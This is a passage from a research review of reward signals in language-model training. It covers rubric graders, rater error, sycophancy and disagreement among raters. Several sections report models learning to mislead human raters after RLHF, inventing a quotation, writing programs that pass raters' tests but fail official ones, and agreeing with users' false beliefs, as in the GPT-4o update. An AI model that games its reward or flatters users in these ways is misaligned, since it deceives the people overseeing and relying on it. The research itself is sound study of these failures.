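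Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, separated two causes of the problem. The first is a grader that gives undeserved credit. They trained models with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, then used three leading models from different companies as judges to recheck the verdicts. At intervals, they looked at the criteria for which an answer had newly gained credit. With the weak grader on medical prompts, all three judges rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

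Both graders mistakenly accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, read in claims that the answers never made, or gave credit just for being on the right topic. An independent check on HealthBench gave the same result. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model was still improving when training ended.

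This casts some doubt on the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, because Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to score them on HealthBench. A grader's agreement with physicians on ordinary answers is also weaker evidence that the grader is reliable once a model has been trained for hundreds of steps to score well with it.

The second cause is the rubric itself. Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the medical rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same three judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers as more complete (up 1.07) but less accurate (down 0.85), less relevant (down 1.10) and far less concise (down 2.91).

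Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward additions too heavily. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include, and only about 9% to checking whether claims were true or to things it should leave out. Listing the facts a reply needs is easier than listing every way it might mislead, which nobody can do. HealthBench, written by physicians, has a milder imbalance, at 76% and 23%. The evidence is a correlation, from one training run per setting, and all the judges were language models. Doctors might have disagreed with the verdicts given without rubrics, but a developer who looked only at the rubric score would have seen nothing wrong.

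*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall when models trained on rubrics answer unfamiliar prompts. It proposes hiding some of the criteria during training so that the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list.

### Whether a rubric makes judgement objective

A rubric can help raters judge whether an answer meets a criterion, though it still leaves room for opinion. DeepMind's raters agreed more often about specific rules than about harm in general, and Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped model graders of every size pick a physician-approved answer over a deliberately worsened copy. But *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a vague criterion leads raters to rely on their overall impressions again, and HealthBench's physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of their cases even with the criterion in front of them.

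Model graders disagree too. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two of them on answers to research questions and found a kappa of 0.53. For the strongest of the three systems tested, kappa fell to 0.31 on the criteria marked as most important. The graders agreed most about the weakest system, whose failures were obvious. This is a problem for training, where telling good answers apart matters most.

Agreement on whether criteria are met also doesn't show that the criteria or their weights are right. In the example of the baby with a fever, the answer that recommended ibuprofen scored 0.35, lower than the 0.5 for the answer that never mentioned a doctor. If a second physician had set the penalty at −4 instead of −8, the first answer would have scored 11/20, or 0.55, and ranked higher. The verdict on every criterion would be the same, so kappa could be 1 with either penalty. HealthBench's agreement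 data can't reveal such differences, because each physician judged criteria that were already fixed. To find them, OpenAI would have to ask several physicians to write rubrics for the same conversation independently, then count how often the rubrics ranked the same answers differently.

*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical test, objects that HealthBench's physicians gave no clear reason for ranking one point above another and did not tie their criteria to published evidence. It instead derives criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, checked HealthBench Professional's 1,135 criteria against clinical guidelines, using a language model and some manual review. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in a guideline, 67 had none and 28 contradicted one. For the other nine, evidence or consensus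 was lacking, according to the guideline.

That is a good result for the physicians, and it answers much of the complaint about evidence, at least for this later version. The 28 contradictions still matter, because a model could lose points there for following the guideline. The check didn't cover the weights, and a guideline that gives the right dose rarely shows how many points that dose should earn compared with a clear explanation. Guidelines also can't settle the 150 criteria the researchers set aside as non-clinical, such as those on formatting or asking the user for more information. Whether an assistant should answer at once or ask a question first is partly a choice about what sort of assistant to build.

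Rubrics can also favour qualities that are easy to score. For *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature marked 24 essays by language models and six by school students on a 100-point rubric. The models' essays scored 18 points higher on average, mainly because they earned more for formal features and organisation. The school students' essays did as well or better on two creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, where the readers agreed least. Even with the same judgements, dividing the 100 points differently would have changed the models' lead.

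## An experiment in which raters approved more wrong answers

In Scale AI's rubric experiments, where language models did all the judging, models earned higher scores while their answers got worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether something similar happens when people judge. They asked raters to check a model's answers from before and after RLHF, on problems whose correct answers the researchers already knew. The raters approved more of the answers from after RLHF, although the training had barely made the model more accurate.

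### Two tasks with a time limit

In the first task, each question was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The rater saw the passage, question, options and argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Three to five people working without a time limit had already determined the correct option. The other option was the most popular of the question's three original wrong answers.

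In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a hard programming problem, and the rater had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Raters could write their own tests and run the program. Each problem had an average of 34 official tests, and the researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 raters through Upwork to judge answers to the questions. They were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and all were native English speakers. Ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience judged the programs. The researchers had started with 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, and dropped the rest after a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, they earned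 between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were. Raters in both groups did not know which version of the model they were judging and never saw the same problem twice.

The researchers trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained on judgements of similar arguments that people made without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

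### More approval, little more accuracy

Each version answered 250 questions and wrote 250 programs. Accuracy barely rose in any of the three setups, but the raters' verdicts changed a lot:

| Source of the training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
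| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so raters were judging wrong answers to the same problems.

For programs, the error rate rose by 14.4 points and approval by 14.3. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the first row, errors rose much more than approval, which suggests that raters also rejected more correct answers. The 58.5% error rate is worse than tossing a coin, partly because an "unsure" verdict counted as a rejection, and so as an error whenever the answer was correct.

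Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two question setups and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible raters could not have produced these results alone. Raters also put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and tested them with more varied inputs.

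### Why training made errors harder to notice

The reward in RLHF is an estimate of what raters will approve. If c is the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that raters approve and f the share of wrong answers they approve, then:

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Suppose half the answers are correct, and raters approve 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so overall approval is 50%. Raising accuracy to 60% raises approval by only 2 points. If accuracy stays at 50% but wrong answers become convincing enough for raters to approve 65% of them, approval rises by 12.5 points. Training reinforces whatever earned the reward, so the model can learn to give convincing wrong answers without intending to deceive. If raters approved 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, raising accuracy from 50% to 60% would raise approval by 9 points.

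As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and raters' approval of their wrong answers rose much less. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seems to have caused most of the problem.

One question asked about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. Both versions of the model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would gain money. The original model gave a general argument, while the trained one invented a quotation with figures for the benefit to the British and American economies. A rater approved the trained model's answer, explaining that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

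In one programming problem, a cinema clerk who starts with no money must give change to a queue of customers. The original model's program tried to read customers who might not exist, an error the rater easily spotted. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no such obvious fault, and it passed all five tests the rater wrote. On another problem, the trained model's program passed every test a rater tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so raters had to rely more on their own simple tests.

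### Objections to the experiment

The time limits were tight. Reading 3,700 words takes most people about 15 minutes, so raters with three minutes had to search the passage for relevant sentences. Wen and colleagues took their limits from earlier studies and point out that much real feedback comes from untrained users who spend about a minute on a judgement. Google's contractors have also reported short limits. When the reward model was trained on judgements from people with no time limit, approval of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. This only partly answers the objection that the limits were too short, because the raters who judged the finished model still had three minutes.

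The raters were also few and not very varied, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare people of different ability. They chose people with relevant skills, paid them for accuracy and removed those who agreed blindly, so there is little reason to expect typical crowdworkers to do better, though specialists might. The evidence is weaker for programs, where the result from ten students was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for both question setups).

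The programming result also depends on a reward that the researchers invented. A program had to pass only two easy tests, so the model gained nothing from solving the hard cases or writing readable code, whereas a human rater might have penalised a tangled program. The researchers reply that their reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. The reward was therefore a fair stand-in for raters at the start of training, but a model can learn to exploit differences between the two as training goes on.

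Finally, the models were small even for 2024. Stronger models get far more of these problems right, but their remaining errors may be harder to find. The experiment can't show which effect matters more.

### Confident wording and length

A year earlier, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had tested whether confident wording conceals errors (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023). They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers, who had been told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, then marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. For comparison, the researchers checked 300 examples of each kind of error themselves.

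The researchers found factual errors in 12.5% of the cautious answers and 24.6% of the assertive ones. The crowdworkers found them in 7.1% of the cautious answers but only 2.2% of the assertive ones. The researchers knew what they were testing and admit that their ratings were not strictly unbiased, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between their ratings and the crowdworkers'.

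Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the assertiveness and overall quality of answers, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that confidence raises scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. But in an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. A reward model trained on such scores would therefore favour accuracy only weakly.

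Crowdworkers' overall impression of an answer also affected how they checked it for errors. When the researchers substituted an answer to a different question, crowdworkers marked it as less factually accurate, even though a statement's truth doesn't depend on the question. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then found faults that fit that judgment.

Length can similarly hide errors. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. They also cite a study by Samia Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. A long answer looks thorough and leaves raters less time to check each claim. If a rater has three minutes,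 going from five claims to twenty cuts the time for each from 36 seconds to 9. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 reward model was also much worse at picking the correct answer when the wrong one was longer.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval in this way. For example, a model that knows John Donne wrote a certain poem may discuss it as Sylvia Plath's if the user says she wrote it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether a reply matched the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices.

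Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. But the effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies, all else being equal.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and prepared two replies to each. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed as convincingly as possible. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. For the hardest ones, the reward model behind Claude 2, trained on a mix of human and AI judgements, scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes show that a persuasive falsehood can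 mislead people who cannot look up the facts, even when it does not flatter their own beliefs.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), working at Meta, re-examined Anthropic's data along with Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by people in five countries. They objected that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 for false claims about moral or personal matters. For false claims of this kind, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

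These results are evidence against a general preference for flattery, but they don't rule out that Chatbot Arena voters reward it in some cases. A language model judged how agreeable each reply was, but its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched human labels about 92% of the time in separate checks. Model graders can also increase inappropriate agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with rubrics that emphasised qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the rubrics played these qualities down. Across 14 models, adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

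Sycophancy persisted in newer models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests from 2025 in which models from seven families accepted a user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. It also describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them less biased, which suggests that users' ratings may not reveal sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

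OpenAI ran into this problem with feedback from ordinary users rather than paid raters. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful separately, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

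Users who press these buttons have no guidelines, may care deeply about the answer and can respond before finding out whether the advice was good, whereas contractors usually follow guidelines and judge answers to other people's questions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has not published how much contractors' ratings contributed to the main reward signal, so the case provides little evidence about whether those ratings would have prevented the problem or made it worse.

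Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

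### Fact-checking tools and AI help for raters

One response is to give raters better tools. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's model Gemini. Crowdworkers, who could search the web, judged whether each sentence was accurate. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time and the majority verdict 80.6%. An AI fact-checker that also searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

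However, people were more accurate than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Leaving only these sentences to people raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%. The researchers then gave different groups of crowdworkers different amounts of help with these sentences. Seeing only the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations raised crowdworkers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. With this help, accuracy on the full set rose to 91.3%.

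Showing crowdworkers the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that raters given a persuasive explanation may defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of asking them.

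The benefit also disappeared as crowdworkers gained experience. In a later round, those without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Seeing the evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but people also worked more slowly. They judged about 13 sentences an hour in the later round, averaged across groups with and without help, compared with 25 in the first. Some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

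## PRISM and PluriHarms: how raters differ from each other and from themselves

PRISM and PluriHarms are public datasets that record who gave each rating on questions such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion, or how much harm a question about reverse-engineering an app could do. These questions have no correct answer to check a rating against, unlike the factual accuracy of Gemini's sentences, which crowdworkers could judge rightly or wrongly. Researchers can use the datasets to study disagreement that most rating programmes average away.

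### PRISM's 1,500 participants

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, using Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The British and American samples, of about 300 people each, roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Despite the range of birth countries, all of them spoke English, and the group was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

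Each participant completed a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four language models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what made an answer good.

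In the survey, nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Participants disagreed widely on whether a model should reflect the user's own values, and the average score was 54. These stated preferences were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for choosing a particular answer.

The models' ranking depended on who was rating and what they talked about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. The top ten also changed across random samples of 100 people, so chance may explain some of these shifts. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed when people asked the same thing, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious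 participants asked.

The researchers then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Panels of 10 or 20 Americans were more likely than panels of 100 to choose a model that the wider US sample rated poorly. Panels of 100 men served that sample worse than representative panels did. Panels of 100 white people seemed to serve it better on average than representative panels, but they left non-white participants worse off.

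No model suited most people. An American participant who saw the most popular model's answer beside those of three others would choose it 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

### PluriHarms and the same 150 prompts

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged the same answer. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) instead had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 prompts for harm. The scale ran from 0, as harmless as asking about the weather in Seattle, to 100, as harmful as asking how to traffic children across borders. Raters placed everything else according to their own values. A language model had written the prompts in versions ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and the researchers mostly selected borderline ones.

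People who used social media often or had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. But background and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved crime or harm to children, explained 27%.

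Li and colleagues point out that the study's design limits how high the first figure can be, because most of the variation is between prompts, and a rater's education cannot explain why people in general find one prompt worse than another. Even so, a developer who knew only a rater's politics and gender could predict little about how that person would rate a particular prompt.

A rater's earlier judgements were more informative. Given 100 of one person's ratings, GPT-4.1 predicted the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. The error was about 25 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead, and 23 when it was given a written profile of the person's values based on their ratings. So raters are somewhat consistent from one prompt to the next, though part of that consistency may come from how they use the scale. If someone rarely rates anything above 60, a model can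 use that habit to predict their ratings without any information about their values.

### What happens to a model trained on different groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how such differences affect a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers that a small model without safety training gave to gender-related prompts. Each person judged five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness.

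Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered categories, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in the ratings themselves.

Raters within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the political and ethnic groups.

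The researchers then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings did 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants'. In each comparison, the group that had judged the original answers more harshly produced the better-scoring model. But this doesn't show that the harsher group was right, because the groups disagreed about what was toxic or emotionally aware.

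Technical choices had larger effects:

- **Disagreement:** Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority verdict. If majority voting had lowered toxicity by 10 points, keeping every rating would have lowered it by about 15.
- **Rating scale:** A five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than a yes/no scale, for which the researchers dropped neutral ratings.
- **Training method:** Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, improved toxicity about eight times as much as a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, and emotional awareness about three times as much.

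The first result is good evidence against discarding minority ratings without checking the effect. But each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating may also have given the models up to three times as many training examples. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents more points of view, and each trained model still ended up with one way of answering.

### How a 60–40 split becomes one preference

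Suppose 60% of raters firmly prefer a blunt answer, A, and 40% firmly prefer a gentle one, B. With the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on all their comparisons scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The size of that gap reflects the split, but if the dataset includes only the majority verdict on each pair, A wins every time and the split is lost.

Even if the developer keeps every vote, training the language model can turn a small lead into near-certainty. Zhang and colleagues applied an e^(r/β) rule to rubrics, in which a smaller β gives the reward more influence. Under this rule, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. A model that originally gave each answer half the time would then give A about 98% of the time. It would reproduce the 60–40 split only if β were 1.

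If a compromise, C, is added and is everybody's second choice, A still beats it by 60 to 40. The model therefore learns to rank A above C, even though 40% of raters like A least and nobody ranks C last.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked in Malaysia for acceptable answers that lose out in this way. One example is the year of the country's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A training target that allows only one winning answer has to favour one date over the other.

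Twenty Malaysians took part in the study, and three of them judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. They marked each of three answers as acceptable or not, instead of choosing the best. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority, so picking a single winner would have passed over at least one of them.

Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, which is close to the 79% observed. The result shows that people often accept several answers, but not that those answers reflect different cultural viewpoints. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, and Chua and colleagues found some based on coherent local, practical or cultural considerations.

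### Ways to preserve disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect a range of views. An "Overton" model presents several reasonable answers, so in the 60–40 example it would offer both the blunt and the gentle one. A steerable model can adopt a particular perspective, so the user could choose between the two. A distributional model gives answers in the same proportions as a chosen population, so it would be blunt 60% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey but less useful for giving advice, because a user who wants a gentle answer would get one only 40% of the time.

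Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group and combine them by an explicit rule. Suppose the larger group scores A at 90, C at 50 and B at 10, and the smaller group scores A at 10, C at 50 and B at 90. Weighted by group size, the averages are 58 for A, 50 for C and 42 for B, so A wins. A rule that maximises the score of the worst-off group picks C, because A and B each leave one group with a score of 10. MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Chua and colleagues cite, uses this kind of rule.

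Such a rule protects minorities, but it ignores group size, so a group of 1% could block an answer that the other 99% love. Someone also has to decide which groups count. Ali and colleagues found low agreement within groups, which suggests that a reward model for women, for example, would average away many disagreements among women.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) raises a similar problem with an earlier method that uses separate models to simulate different communities. The method assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. The paper instead uses data on how people's values are distributed for each question. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM's profiles and ratings to study fine-tuning for individual users rather than groups.

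Another approach is to change what a model grader predicts. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained graders to estimate what share of a population would prefer one answer to another. In one version, the grader sees a single vote on each pair and earns:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the grader's estimate of the share who prefer A, and y is 1 if the sampled voter preferred A and 0 otherwise. If 60% prefer A, a grader that always answers 1 earns 0.6 on average, while one that answers 0.6 earns 0.76, the highest possible average. The grader can therefore learn to predict a split even if only one person judges each pair.

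With this reward, a grader based on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.126 when the untrained model stated its confidence and 0.084 with the best of the simpler corrections. One vote on each of 50,000 prompts also worked better than ten votes on each of 5,000. The experiment shows that a grader can learn a distribution of opinions, but the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen characters, not from human raters.

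Even with an accurate estimate of a 60–40 split, the developer also has to decide what the model should do about it. The developer could follow the majority, as a vote would under Coyne's authority model, or look for a compromise.

### Whether raters have a preference to record

These remedies assume that raters' answers express real preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the answers often don't. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

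Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response:

- **Non-attitude:** The rater has no real preference and answers only because the task requires it. Developers should exclude the response or give it less weight.
- **Constructed preference:** The rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out, and may form a different one next time. Developers should improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously.
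- **Measurement artifact:** The score reflects inattention or confusion about the task. Developers should fix the task or screen the raters.
- **Genuine preference:** The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully settled one. Developers can train on it and use methods that preserve disagreement.

To see how consistent raters were, the researchers compared the scores each person gave to similar items. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely these lists matched, with 1 meaning identical. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted scores at least 15 points apart as conflicting, and found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

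In 44 of the PRISM conflicts, the same person had scored exactly the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One participant said "Hello" and scored the reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt, which suggested that the participant had not read it properly the first time.

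PluriHarms examined whether wording alone changed the ratings. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

### How much the inconsistency figures show

The two headline rates include many differences that are not inconsistencies. Only 65 of the 136 conflicts in PRISM involved identical answers. In the other 71, participants had scored different answers, as PRISM asked them to, and may have liked one better. A robustness check on a far larger set of PRISM pairs found a conflict rate of about 55%, and the paper does not clearly explain the difference.

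The PluriHarms rate comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered four of those pairs not equivalent. In one of the four, the first prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. The researchers expected the second to get a higher harm rating, and on average it scored 23 points higher. Yet a rater who scored it at least 15 points higher still counted toward the 35.7%. The rate was also high among the three pairs judged equivalent, where 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points, but two of those pairs account for most of the differences.

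The 44 repeats are better evidence of instability, but they can't show how common each type of response is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases with conflicting scores. They then judged whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, which mostly explains why they classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Some conflicts could instead have arisen because PRISM participants scored answers side by side, so the same greeting could look excellent beside poor replies and ordinary beside good ones. The researchers acknowledge that they could not observe what raters were thinking and that others might classify borderline cases differently.

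They also studied how inconsistent raters affect harm labels. They measured each PluriHarms rater's consistency by comparing how much the rater's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much those scores varied among randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

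The appendix suggests a smaller effect. In simulations with panels of five, 17 labels changed when only the more consistent raters took part, and 11 changed with only the less consistent ones. If the simulations included all 150 prompts, 17 labels is about 11% and the combined total of 28 is about 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

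This measure is also a doubtful way to identify unreliable raters. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts of very different severity, so a careful person might give 10 to a mild question about self-harm and 90 to a dangerous one. Someone who rates every mention of self-harm at 80 would look more consistent. Filtering by this measure could therefore favour people who react to the topic over people who consider the details, which might help explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

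Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way would improve a reward model. They found that background and psychological traits did not usefully predict inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid it by screening out particular groups.

### Telling error, values and unsettled preferences apart

When NVIDIA discards items on which HelpSteer raters differ widely, it treats much of the disagreement as error. Researchers who want separate reward models or graders that predict proportions treat the disagreement as a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some raters may have no settled preference. A single round of ratings cannot show which explanation is right.

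Showing raters the same item twice can separate stable differences between them from chance. If 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B, two different raters agree 52% of the time, but each rater agrees with their own earlier choice 100% of the time. If instead every rater has a 60% chance of choosing A each time, both figures are 52%.

When raters change their own answers, researchers need further checks to separate carelessness from the lack of a settled preference. They can reword an item without changing its meaning and mix in items with obvious answers:

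| Source of disagreement | Same item after a delay | Same item in different words | Items with an obvious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The answer sometimes changes | Changes do not follow the wording | The rater makes mistakes here too |
| Different values | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same | The rater answers correctly |
| No settled preference | The answer often changes | The answer may follow the wording | The rater answers correctly |

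Real raters will show a mix of these patterns, and a changed answer can still be informative. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time has a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on such preferences. They worry that a model may also learn raters' responses to wording or presentation order.

The existing data suggest that ratings are not all arbitrary. GPT-4.1 could predict PluriHarms raters better from their own past ratings than from the group's averages, which would be impossible if each rating were pure noise. Most raters' scores also varied less within a theme than among random prompts. But neither result shows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from values, and neither dataset included planned repeats of items.

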